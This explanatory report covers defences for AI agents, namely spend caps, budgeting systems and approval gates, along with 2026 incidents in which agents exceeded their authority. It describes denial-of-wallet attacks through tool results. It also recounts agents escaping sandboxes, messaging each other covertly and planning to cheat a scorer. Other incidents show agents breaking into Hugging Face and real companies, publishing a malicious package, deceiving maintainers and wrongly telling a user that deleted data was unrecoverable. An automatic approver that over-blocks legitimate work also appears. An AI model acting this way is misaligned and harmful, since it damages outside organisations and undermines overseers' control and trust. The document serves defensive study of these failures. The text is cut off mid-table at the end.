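A denial-of-wallet attack makes the victim pay for useless work. In September 2026, Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested such attacks with DoW-Bench, a set of experiments in which the attacker controls what one of an AI agent's tools returns but has no access to the victim's computer or credentials. The user asks an ordinary question, the agent calls a tool that the company has already approved, and the tool's reply is needlessly long or encourages the agent to continue.

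The researchers measured amplification by dividing a session's total input by the input of its first call. The highest figure across 243 sessions with six families of models was 14,293. Yet none of the 78 sessions whose price they could calculate cost more than $3.40.

Amplification can be this high at so little cost because the first prompt may be very short. If each tool result is 2,000 model tokens and the agent runs for 20 turns, a first prompt of 5,000 tokens gives an amplification of 96. A first prompt of 50 tokens gives 7,620 even though the total input is smaller, so the ratio is a poor guide to the size of the bill.

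Attacked sessions still cost 82 cents on average, compared with 1.4 cents for normal ones, which never cost more than 2.5 cents. If a company ran 1,000 sessions a day and all of them were attacked, its daily bill would rise from $14 to $820. The damage could exceed the $3.40, because Zhang, Xia and colleagues limited turns and spending to protect their own accounts.

But the normal sessions used a different task, so the comparison is rough. In a stricter test, where attacked and normal sessions both took four turns, the most expensive attack raised the cost by 31%, and one kind of attack hardly raised it. The attacks did most of their damage by keeping the agent running for more turns. Some models stopped early on their own, and all nine runs of the simplest attack on Llama 3.3 ended within two turns.

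Most of the models, such as GPT-4o, were old by late 2026, but a small test with GPT-5.5 suggests that the mechanism still works. The researchers added about 400 model tokens of padding to a single tool result, and the padding reappeared in every later call. The agent completed its task in all eight sessions, so a user looking only at the answers would not have noticed a problem.

### Keeping, compressing or deleting the record

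A harness could save money by deleting old tool results, since the cost comes from resending them. Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared three policies on two models. One kept every result, another deleted all but the latest, and the third replaced older results with short summaries of the facts in them. Fixed rules produced the summaries, so they required no extra model calls.

In tasks where each new result repeated the facts so far, keeping all earlier results cost 22% to 36% more than deleting them and 21% to 30% more than compressing them. These tasks had only three tool steps, and the savings would probably be larger in longer runs, where the harness resends each result more often.

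With deletion, agents using either model completed only 2 of the 12 tasks that required information from earlier results. With compression, they completed 10 with one model and 11 with the other, about as many as when the harness kept everything. This is good evidence for compressing the record, but only where fixed rules can find the important facts. The researchers designed the results used in these experiments, whereas it may be unclear which details in a real web page or log file will matter later.

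### Limits that stopped recorded attacks

Compression makes each turn cheaper but doesn't end a loop. The researchers therefore added four limits, which the harness checks before it sends anything back to the model. The middle of their three settings was:

| What it limits | Setting |
|---|---|
| Size of the input | 20,000 model tokens in one call, 50,000 in a session |
| Growth between calls | 10,000 model tokens, or three times the first prompt if the increase is more than 2,000 |
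| Use of tools | 5 turns in a row, 3 calls in one turn, 15 calls in total |
| Spending | $0.10 in a session |

When applied to recordings of 41 attacks, the limits stopped every one at all three settings. Without the limit on growth, the other limits still stopped the attacks, but for most kinds of attack, several times as much money had been spent by then. The growth limit wrongly stopped only 2 of 1,050 normal sessions.

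Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so this result alone doesn't show what a determined attacker could achieve. The researchers also built seven sequences to test the limits, most of them designed to stay below the growth limit. The other limits stopped these, and none cost more than 10.5 cents. In live tests of 25 attacks, the harness stopped 23 before the next call, and the provider rejected the other two because they were too large.

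The settings suit short tasks. The 20-turn example at the start of this section would reach the limit on consecutive tool turns after five turns, and its ninth call would exceed the size limit. In a test with 60 legitimate jobs of 8 to 12 steps, the limit on tool turns interrupted every job. The researchers then changed it to act only if the record was also growing suspiciously. After that, it interrupted none of them, and the four limits together still stopped all 41 attacks. However, the spending limit alone still cut off seven of the jobs.

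### Work cut off halfway

A cap that stops a legitimate job wastes the money already spent on it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues gave an agent 24 jobs with ten milestones each. The agent completed 13 under a fixed cap of $0.10. The cap cut off nine others, all after the ninth milestone.

Another cap started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the harness confirmed the agent's progress. The agent completed 22 of the 24 jobs, at an average cost of 11.3 cents, compared with 9.9 cents under the fixed cap. This shows that a few cents can make a large difference, but not that tying money to progress helps, because a fixed cap of $0.16 might have done just as well. Caching may also have affected the outcome, since eight of the nine interruptions came when the fixed cap ran first and the agent could reuse less stored text.

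Some interruptions cause harm beyond wasted money. A restarted job may pay a supplier twice, as can happen when a payment tool times out. The harness therefore has to check what the agent has already done before restarting the job, and it needs enough money left to finish the work.

### Bounded Autonomy

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, propose a system with a separate budget for such recoveries. They published it in November 2026. It works as follows:

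1. **Fixed subtasks.** Trusted software outside the agent, called the host, divides the job into subtasks before work starts. The agent can plan within a subtask but can't create new ones.
2. **One budget for each subtask.** The host sets the budget from normal runs of similar tasks and the size of the first request, plus a margin of 2%. Retrying, restarting or renaming the agent doesn't renew it.
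3. **Reservations.** Every call goes through a gateway, which reserves the maximum cost, makes the call, records what it used and returns the rest. If the gateway can't tell whether a call went through, it keeps the money reserved.
4. **Independent checks.** The host looks at the company's own records to decide whether a subtask is complete, and doesn't rely on the agent's word. It then passes a short summary to the next subtask instead of the whole conversation.
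5. **Limited recovery.** The host keeps 10% of the total budget for interrupted subtasks and allows at most three attempts in a run. It never refills this pool, and it checks what the agent has already done before allowing a retry.

The short summaries address the main cause of rising costs. In the earlier example, splitting 200 turns into ten parts, each starting with a fresh record, cut the input from 40.8 million to 4.8 million model tokens.

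Chen, Lyu and colleagues tested the system on 127 simulated tasks, mainly in customer service. With a Qwen model and no attack, it used almost exactly as many model tokens as an agent without the defence, and both completed 76% of the tasks. The table shows the results for the strongest version of each attack:

| Attack | Model tokens per task, without and with the defence | Tasks completed, without and with the defence |
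|---|---|---|
| Long text added to the record up to four times | 274,700 and 212,800 | 57% and 43% |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 and about 211,000 | 3 percentage points lower with the defence |
| Four false time-out errors | 218,300 and 207,200 | 43% and 48% |

The defence kept the cost close to its normal level under every attack. It saved the most against the attack that used a large tool result, where a simple limit on the size of results might have achieved much of the same saving. The experiment doesn't show whether it would have, because it compared the complete system with an agent that had no spending cap. The defence saved 23% of the model tokens against repeated additions to the record, but the agent also completed noticeably fewer tasks.

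Without the recovery budget, the defended agent completed only 21% to 31% of tasks under attack, depending on the kind of attack. With it, the agent completed 55% to 64% and used less than 40% of the money in the pool. This is strong evidence that a cap needs a way to finish interrupted work.

The design suits jobs that a company can describe in advance and check in its own records, such as changing a booking. It would be much harder to apply to open-ended research, where nobody knows the subtasks at the start. Chen and colleagues fitted the budgets separately for each model and type of task, so a company would have to refit them when it changed models.

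### Microsoft's case against relying on a cap

Microsoft argues that a budget cap alone is not enough. A monthly cap relies on a total that may not arrive until the expensive run has ended. A gateway that counts spending by API key can't group requests by run, particularly if a run uses several keys or providers. A cap that stops a run at the last moment doesn't make the run cheaper or help it finish.

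TokenOps therefore gives each run an identifier, which every agent and service involved passes on, and counts all their spending in the shared ledger. It also tries to correct a run before stopping it:

- At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer with what it already has.
- If the agent keeps repeating an action and getting the same result, it adds a correction to the prompt, and stops the run if that fails.
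- If a tool returns too much text, it stores the text and gives the agent a reference to it.
- If the next call might not fit the remaining budget, it shortens the permitted answer or stops the run.

Fixed rules make all these decisions. Microsoft left models out of them so that an agent could not decide whether to stop itself.

In 27 trials across two kinds of agent, TokenOps reduced the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. However, Microsoft was testing its own product, ran few trials, and compared it with having no controls. An ordinary cap would also have reduced the cost, so the trials don't show how much of the saving came from the corrections.

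Microsoft's criticism applies well to monthly tallies but less well to caps that reserve money before it is spent or limit individual sessions, as LiteLLM's already can. In TokenOps's default mode, parallel agents may still overspend briefly because each process saves time by checking a local copy of the total and updating the shared ledger after the call. A stricter mode reads the shared ledger before every call, which takes longer.

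Correcting a run may also make its answers worse, since a cheaper model with less information finishes the job. Microsoft acknowledges that TokenOps can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its completion figures count runs that finished within the cap, so a company would have to check separately whether the cheaper runs produced usable answers.

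## Evidence on approval gates

A spend cap limits what an agent can use up, but some of the most harmful actions cost almost nothing. Deleting a database, for example, can take a single command. An approval gate can stop such an action before it runs, whether the approver is a person, a set of fixed rules or another AI model.

### What a gate must do

A gate has to block the action until it is approved, so instructing the agent to ask first is not enough. A review afterwards may come too late, since undoing a change can't recall a password that has already left the company. The agent may also fail to undo harmful changes. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for also destroyed a file. One system, YoloFS, showed the agent a summary of its changes after each command so that it could undo them. In 36 runs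 the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those ended in harm.

The approver needs to see what the action will do, what it will affect and where any data will go, but a command's text often doesn't show this. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent asks to run a project's standard clean-up command, which deletes temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another with a different build file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some involved both).

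The effect of an action can also depend on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so an approver can spot the problem only if the prompt also shows the user's restriction and where the file's contents came from.

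An approval should cover only the action shown. Hossain and colleagues' design takes the tool, file and recipient from a trusted record rather than from the agent's description, and checks again if any of them changes.

An approval gate should refuse if nobody answers or the evidence is incomplete, but this can block many legitimate actions. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model in a coding agent's automatic approver. The model declined to give a verdict on any of the 197 actions that needed a closer look. The product treats a missing verdict as a refusal, so it let through only 1 of 24 out-of-scope actions, down from 10, but in another set of tasks it blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, up from 23.

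### How people answer permission requests

Long before AI agents existed, people were approving security requests without reading them. Hossain and colleagues cite Felt and colleagues, who found in 2012 that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Böhme and Köpsell had found in 2010 that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. However, Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effectiveness of security warnings varied greatly with their design.

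Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a user who judged every request correctly would still approve 99.9% of them. But users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than single commands.

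An experiment by Anthropic gives more direct evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the low catch rate is strong evidence that many people approve prompts without reading them properly.

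Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that about half of the command-line version's active users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Another Anthropic study, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience.

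People's own accounts give a more favorable picture. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time. But 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, so people may stay more attentive to requests that look dangerous.

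Reviews of finished code show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become habituated, but the agents' code may also have improved.

Careful reviewers also miss defects. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident in every task, although they found far more defects in some than in others.

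### What better prompts can achieve

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a prompt matters. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions, and each volunteer answered six harmful and six harmless requests:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
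| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving reviewers more information roughly halved the number of harmful requests they approved, but they took longer and raised a few more false alarms. It is less certain that rearranging the facts helped, because the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. All four error rates are probably lower than they would be in everyday work, because half of the requests were harmful, which would make reviewers suspicious, and twelve decisions are too few to cause much fatigue.

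Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved every action, another saw only the ten that a model had flagged, and a third wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The table covers the seven actions that went too far:

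| Arrangement | Average prompts per person | Blocked | Approved when the person was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Ask about the actions a model flags | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Follow the user's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The rules settled little in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote. They then approved most of the actions they were asked about. Yan's actions were fairly mild, such as a phone call to the airport or a $12 insurance policy, and some participants may have welcomed them. The results are therefore better evidence about agents exceeding their task than about serious harm. They also do not support the idea that people automatically read more carefully when they see fewer prompts, although an 18-action session is too short to test long-term fatigue.

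### Fixed rules and model reviewers

Fixed rules compare a command with a list of patterns, such as risky syntax or protected folders. Wu and colleagues tested CARE, a checker that applies rules first and sends unclear cases to a model. On their tasks with destructive tools, 69.6% of runs still ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without any approval. The rules mainly checked the command, but the danger was in the code it started.

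A model reviewer instead judges whether the action fits the user's request. In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only tools and edits to project files run without this review. For most other actions, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or tool results, which might contain planted instructions. A quick check flags suspicious actions and a slower one reconsiders them. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over, and if nobody is available the run ends.

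In Anthropic's tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With only 52 such cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the repository's history.

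OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access. An automated reviewer sees only its requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which the reviewer saw 720 and refused seven. After three of those refusals, the agent stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720. On artificial test cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that overstepped the user's wishes.

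Independent tests with deliberately vague instructions produced far worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode let through 81.0% of out-of-scope actions. Yang and colleagues later ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products. Claude Code missed 54%, Qwen Code 80% and Codex 93%.

These figures are partly a result of what the reviewers didn't know. In one task, the user asks for old files to be deleted but doesn't mention that only their own files should go. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke a limit like this, which was in neither the request nor the tools' output. A person who made the request would know the limit, which is an advantage of human approval. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the three reviewers missed between 8% and 26% of the same actions and also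 blocked fewer legitimate ones. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the agents proposed no actions that the researchers labelled out of scope. Clear limits therefore help both the agent and its reviewer, although the researchers took theirs from the answer key and a company would have to write its own.

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox without network access and shows a model reviewer what changed. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 7.8% of the tasks with destructive tools, while Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks with harmless tools. Without seeing the changes, the same reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. Caper handles only shell commands, and Wu and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker who had adapted to it.

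The next table sets the main results side by side. The tests differ too much for a ranking across studies, but comparisons within a study are fairer:

| Approver | Test | Harm missed | Harmless work blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, short prompt | Hossain and colleagues | 55.0% | 8.3% |
| People, prompt showing the combined effect | Hossain and colleagues | 24.2% | 14.2% |
| People, one planted command | Anthropic | 86.4% | Not reported |
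| Auto mode, the same planted commands | Anthropic | 11.0% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, vague instructions | Yang and colleagues | 54% | 37% |
| Auto mode, destructive tools | Wu and colleagues | 62.7% of tasks | 3.9% |
| Mostly fixed rules, destructive tools | Wu and colleagues | 69.6% of tasks | 2.0% |
| Caper, destructive tools | Wu and colleagues | 7.8% of tasks | 1.0% |

Model reviewers are also faster. Caper's took a median of 3.2 seconds, while Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took 16 to 39 seconds with the prompt already in front of them. A person in a meeting may take hours to respond.

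### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents produce 50,000 permission prompts a year, 50 of which are for harmful actions. A filter could approve most of them and send one in 40 to a person. Assume that the 1,250 prompts it sends on include 45 of the harmful ones:

| Arrangement | Prompts a person answers | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| A careful reader, who catches 80% | 50,000 | 10 |
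| Someone who clicks through, and catches 10% | 50,000 | 45 |
| The filter, then a careful reader | 1,250 | 14 (5 by the filter, 9 by the reader) |
| The filter, then someone who clicks through | 1,250 | About 45 (5 by the filter, about 40 by the person) |

A reviewer who carefully read all 50,000 prompts would do best, but such reviewers are hard to find. At 33 seconds per prompt, reading them all would take about 460 hours a year, compared with less than 12 hours for the filtered prompts. The 80% catch rate is also optimistic, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 76% with the best prompt and 45% with the shortest.

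The filter saves time in either case, but it prevents more harm only if it misses few harmful actions and the person reads the remaining prompts more carefully. If it missed 54% of the harmful actions, as auto mode did with vague instructions, 27 would get through without the person seeing them, and the total getting through would rise to about 32 even with a careful reader.

### Fewer gates, and what passes unseen

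The case for fewer gates is that reviewers' attention is limited. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews and becomes less reliable with each one after that. With a capacity of 25 reviews and a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything. Under the best setting, which sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The simulation assumes fatigue, so it can't show that fatigue occurs, and even its best setting sends most actions to a person. But together with the falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, it is a reasonable argument against requiring approval for routine actions.

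Anthropic also reports data on real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Auto mode is nevertheless now the default for new interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

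The main objection is that actions the filter passes go unreviewed. In Ji, Li and colleagues' test, 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached auto mode's reviewer, because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual command wasn't available, agents sometimes got the same result by making such edits. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for its reviewer, warns that the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross a boundary, so an overly broad rule can remove the boundary the reviewer is supposed to guard.

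In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers had refused only six of those 116, so adding their review back would have achieved very little. An attentive expert would probably have caught more, and might also have known about limits that nobody had written down. This favours using a filter for routine work and always sending a short list of irreversible actions, such as deleting production data or signing a contract, to someone who understands them.

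A company can measure whether its approval gates work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvers take and how often they refuse. It also recommends testing whether they notice planted proposals that are clearly wrong but harmless, which the system blocks before they take effect. Planted proposals can also test a filter, and checking a random sample of the actions it passed would be much less informative. In the worked example, the filter passes 48,750 actions, five of them harmful, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 at random would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any of the five.

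## Incidents in which agents exceeded their authority

Agents exceeded their authority on real systems several times in 2026. The best-documented cases come from cybersecurity tests, for which developers switch off some of a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, and the developers published unusually detailed accounts of them. These tests differ from ordinary use, but the agents broke into real organisations that had no part in them.

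### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were or which model they used, but on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

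The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to attack a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. The agents could run commands in a sandbox and install packages through an internal service, but OpenAI intended them to have no contact with the internet or each other. Most ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

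The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the package service did, and agents exploited flaws in it to send their own requests through it. They also used the service to leave each other messages, which required only their permission to install packages. This messaging was silent authority escalation, because the agents used a permission that OpenAI had granted for another purpose.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents found Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and combined them with flaws in the company's software to reach its production systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, gained administrator access to a cluster of machines, copied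 production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages in the package service during training, then used it to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of this around 26 May |
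| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package service | An alert led responders to the test, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Used the service so heavily that it went down | OpenAI found the compromise, rebuilt the service, removed a credential that many agents had shared, and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nobody at the time |
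| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cut them off on 13 July |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test and, on 20 July, to connect its agents with Hugging Face |

The new route to the internet was open for 12 days before OpenAI understood what its agents had done with it. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first ran commands on its systems. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. In early July, responders repaired the flaw they had found, but incident response leaders did not realise that agents were coordinating.

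OpenAI removed the shared credential before the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents got out through other flaws. Separate credentials would not have closed the route through the package service, though they might have made the activity easier to trace.

Stopping the agents did not remove the access they had gained. Most of the agents on the message board had finished by 12 July. A week later, agents running on a different internal model found signing material left over from the earlier activity and used it to make themselves administrators again. Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

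### What OpenAI's agents knew about their limits

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research studied the agents' reasoning during six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote before each step. In a sample of these, agents often stated that their actions were outside the task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

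Over 90% of the agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. A few held back. One declined to join because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, although the agents involved were already working from a hacked machine. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

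OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the answers online, but METR concludes that most of them were trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could cheat undetected. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had found a way to compute the flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

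Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A lower cap on reasoning would probably have kept many agents away, but the test was meant to measure what the models could do with a very large reasoning budget.

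The transcripts are strong evidence that agents recognised the limit and continued anyway, because the agents recorded their reasoning at the time. METR's counts are less certain because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts. METR found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI also chose the period that METR examined and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that no undisclosed redaction affected its conclusions.

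### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in July, and a longer assessment added a fourth in September. In all four, the agent had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a flag. The agent was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

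| Model | What it did outside the exercise | What it reached | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name | Credentials and several hundred rows of production data; it also deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but did not stop for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry for Python software | 15 outside systems, one of which leaked a credential to a security company's live database | PyPI removed the package within about an hour, and the run timed out while the agent prepared another |
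| An internal research model | Searched for other targets after its assigned machine shut down | Applications and cloud accounts belonging to outsiders | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Continued after it was unable to abort its task | Outside organisations' systems | Anthropic has published only a preliminary assessment |

Anthropic found the first three incidents on 24 July, and the earliest dated from April. The fourth happened in January and came to light in August. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the July report by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

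Mythos 5 went furthest beyond what a test might reasonably involve. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, and a phone number to get the email address. To pay for a phone number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and to find cryptocurrency. It then found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. Nobody had authorized it to spend money, and a spend cap on its model calls would not have covered a purchase made through someone else's account.

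#### Misread scope and ignored evidence

Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but wrongly treated it as within the scope of the exercise, because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. Anthropic later replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead far less often. Clear limits might therefore have prevented this incident.

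Mythos 5 is harder to classify. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated and did not revise that conclusion. When Anthropic showed individual results from the run to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the signs, but it explained them away while pursuing the task.

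In these replays, stronger hints that the setting was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but no less likely to act. When Anthropic stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, but it looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays.

A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An instruction given at the start of an hours-long run may therefore have little effect by the end, while a network restriction would work equally well throughout.

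#### Why one model stopped

In July, Anthropic presented the internal model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. But the September assessment reported replays from the point where the model recognised the company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of them, so the original outcome may have been luck.

In another set of replays, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. The model then gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task, and many of OpenAI's agents had tasks that they could not complete. This suggests a simple improvement, which is to give agents a way to report failure. It would not restrain every agent, but it removes one reason to look for a way around the limits. The replays are only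 approximate because another model simulated the responses of outside systems.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents in July 2026, it deliberately gave them internet access and switched off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The agents were authorised to work on two simulated security challenges, not to attack real people, but nothing in the set-up stated or enforced that limit.

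From 25 to 28 July, agents acted against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the agents created fake identities on GitHub, tried to manipulate software maintainers, planted prompt injections and sent deceptive emails. According to Lagonsin's *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026), the most serious case was an attempt to put malicious code into a real open-source project.

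AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, about three days after the activity began, and ended the tests. The attempts failed and AISI knows of no harm, according to the technical report, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes. But strangers had received deceptive messages, and AISI had to work with GitHub to notify them and remove what the agents left behind.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at the two challenges, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers told Axios that the actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate cases.

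Axios also describes a test at Irregular in which OpenAI's models, mistakenly connected to the internet, broke into a real website with the same name as their fictional target. Opus 4.7 made almost the same error. Since this happened with models from two developers, the choice of name and the open connection probably mattered more than anything specific to one model.

### Deletions in ordinary work

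The best-known case outside a security test involved an agent from Replit, a company whose service lets people build and run software by describing what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using the agent to build an application and posting about the project. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

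The freeze withdrew the agent's authority to make changes, but its credentials still allowed them. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but he restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and add a planning-only mode. Separating the databases addresses the cause more directly than a better instruction would, because an agent can't delete a live database that its credentials don't let it access.

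The agent also wrote that it had panicked. Such statements are weak evidence of why an agent acted, since the model produces them afterwards, when asked. In its July report, Anthropic similarly relied on Claude's statements that the internet was simulated. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

In a 2026 case that Salomon and colleagues reported, two coding agents deleted production tables. The configuration was at fault because the agents had production credentials and no approval prompts.

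### Three causes, and the controls that failed

An agent may misread its scope, recognise a limit and exceed it anyway, or have more access than it should, and these causes can combine in one incident. Most of the cases here lacked an approval gate or a narrow credential, so they provide little evidence of how well such controls work.

| Case | Main cause | Failed cell of the threat table |
|---|---|---|
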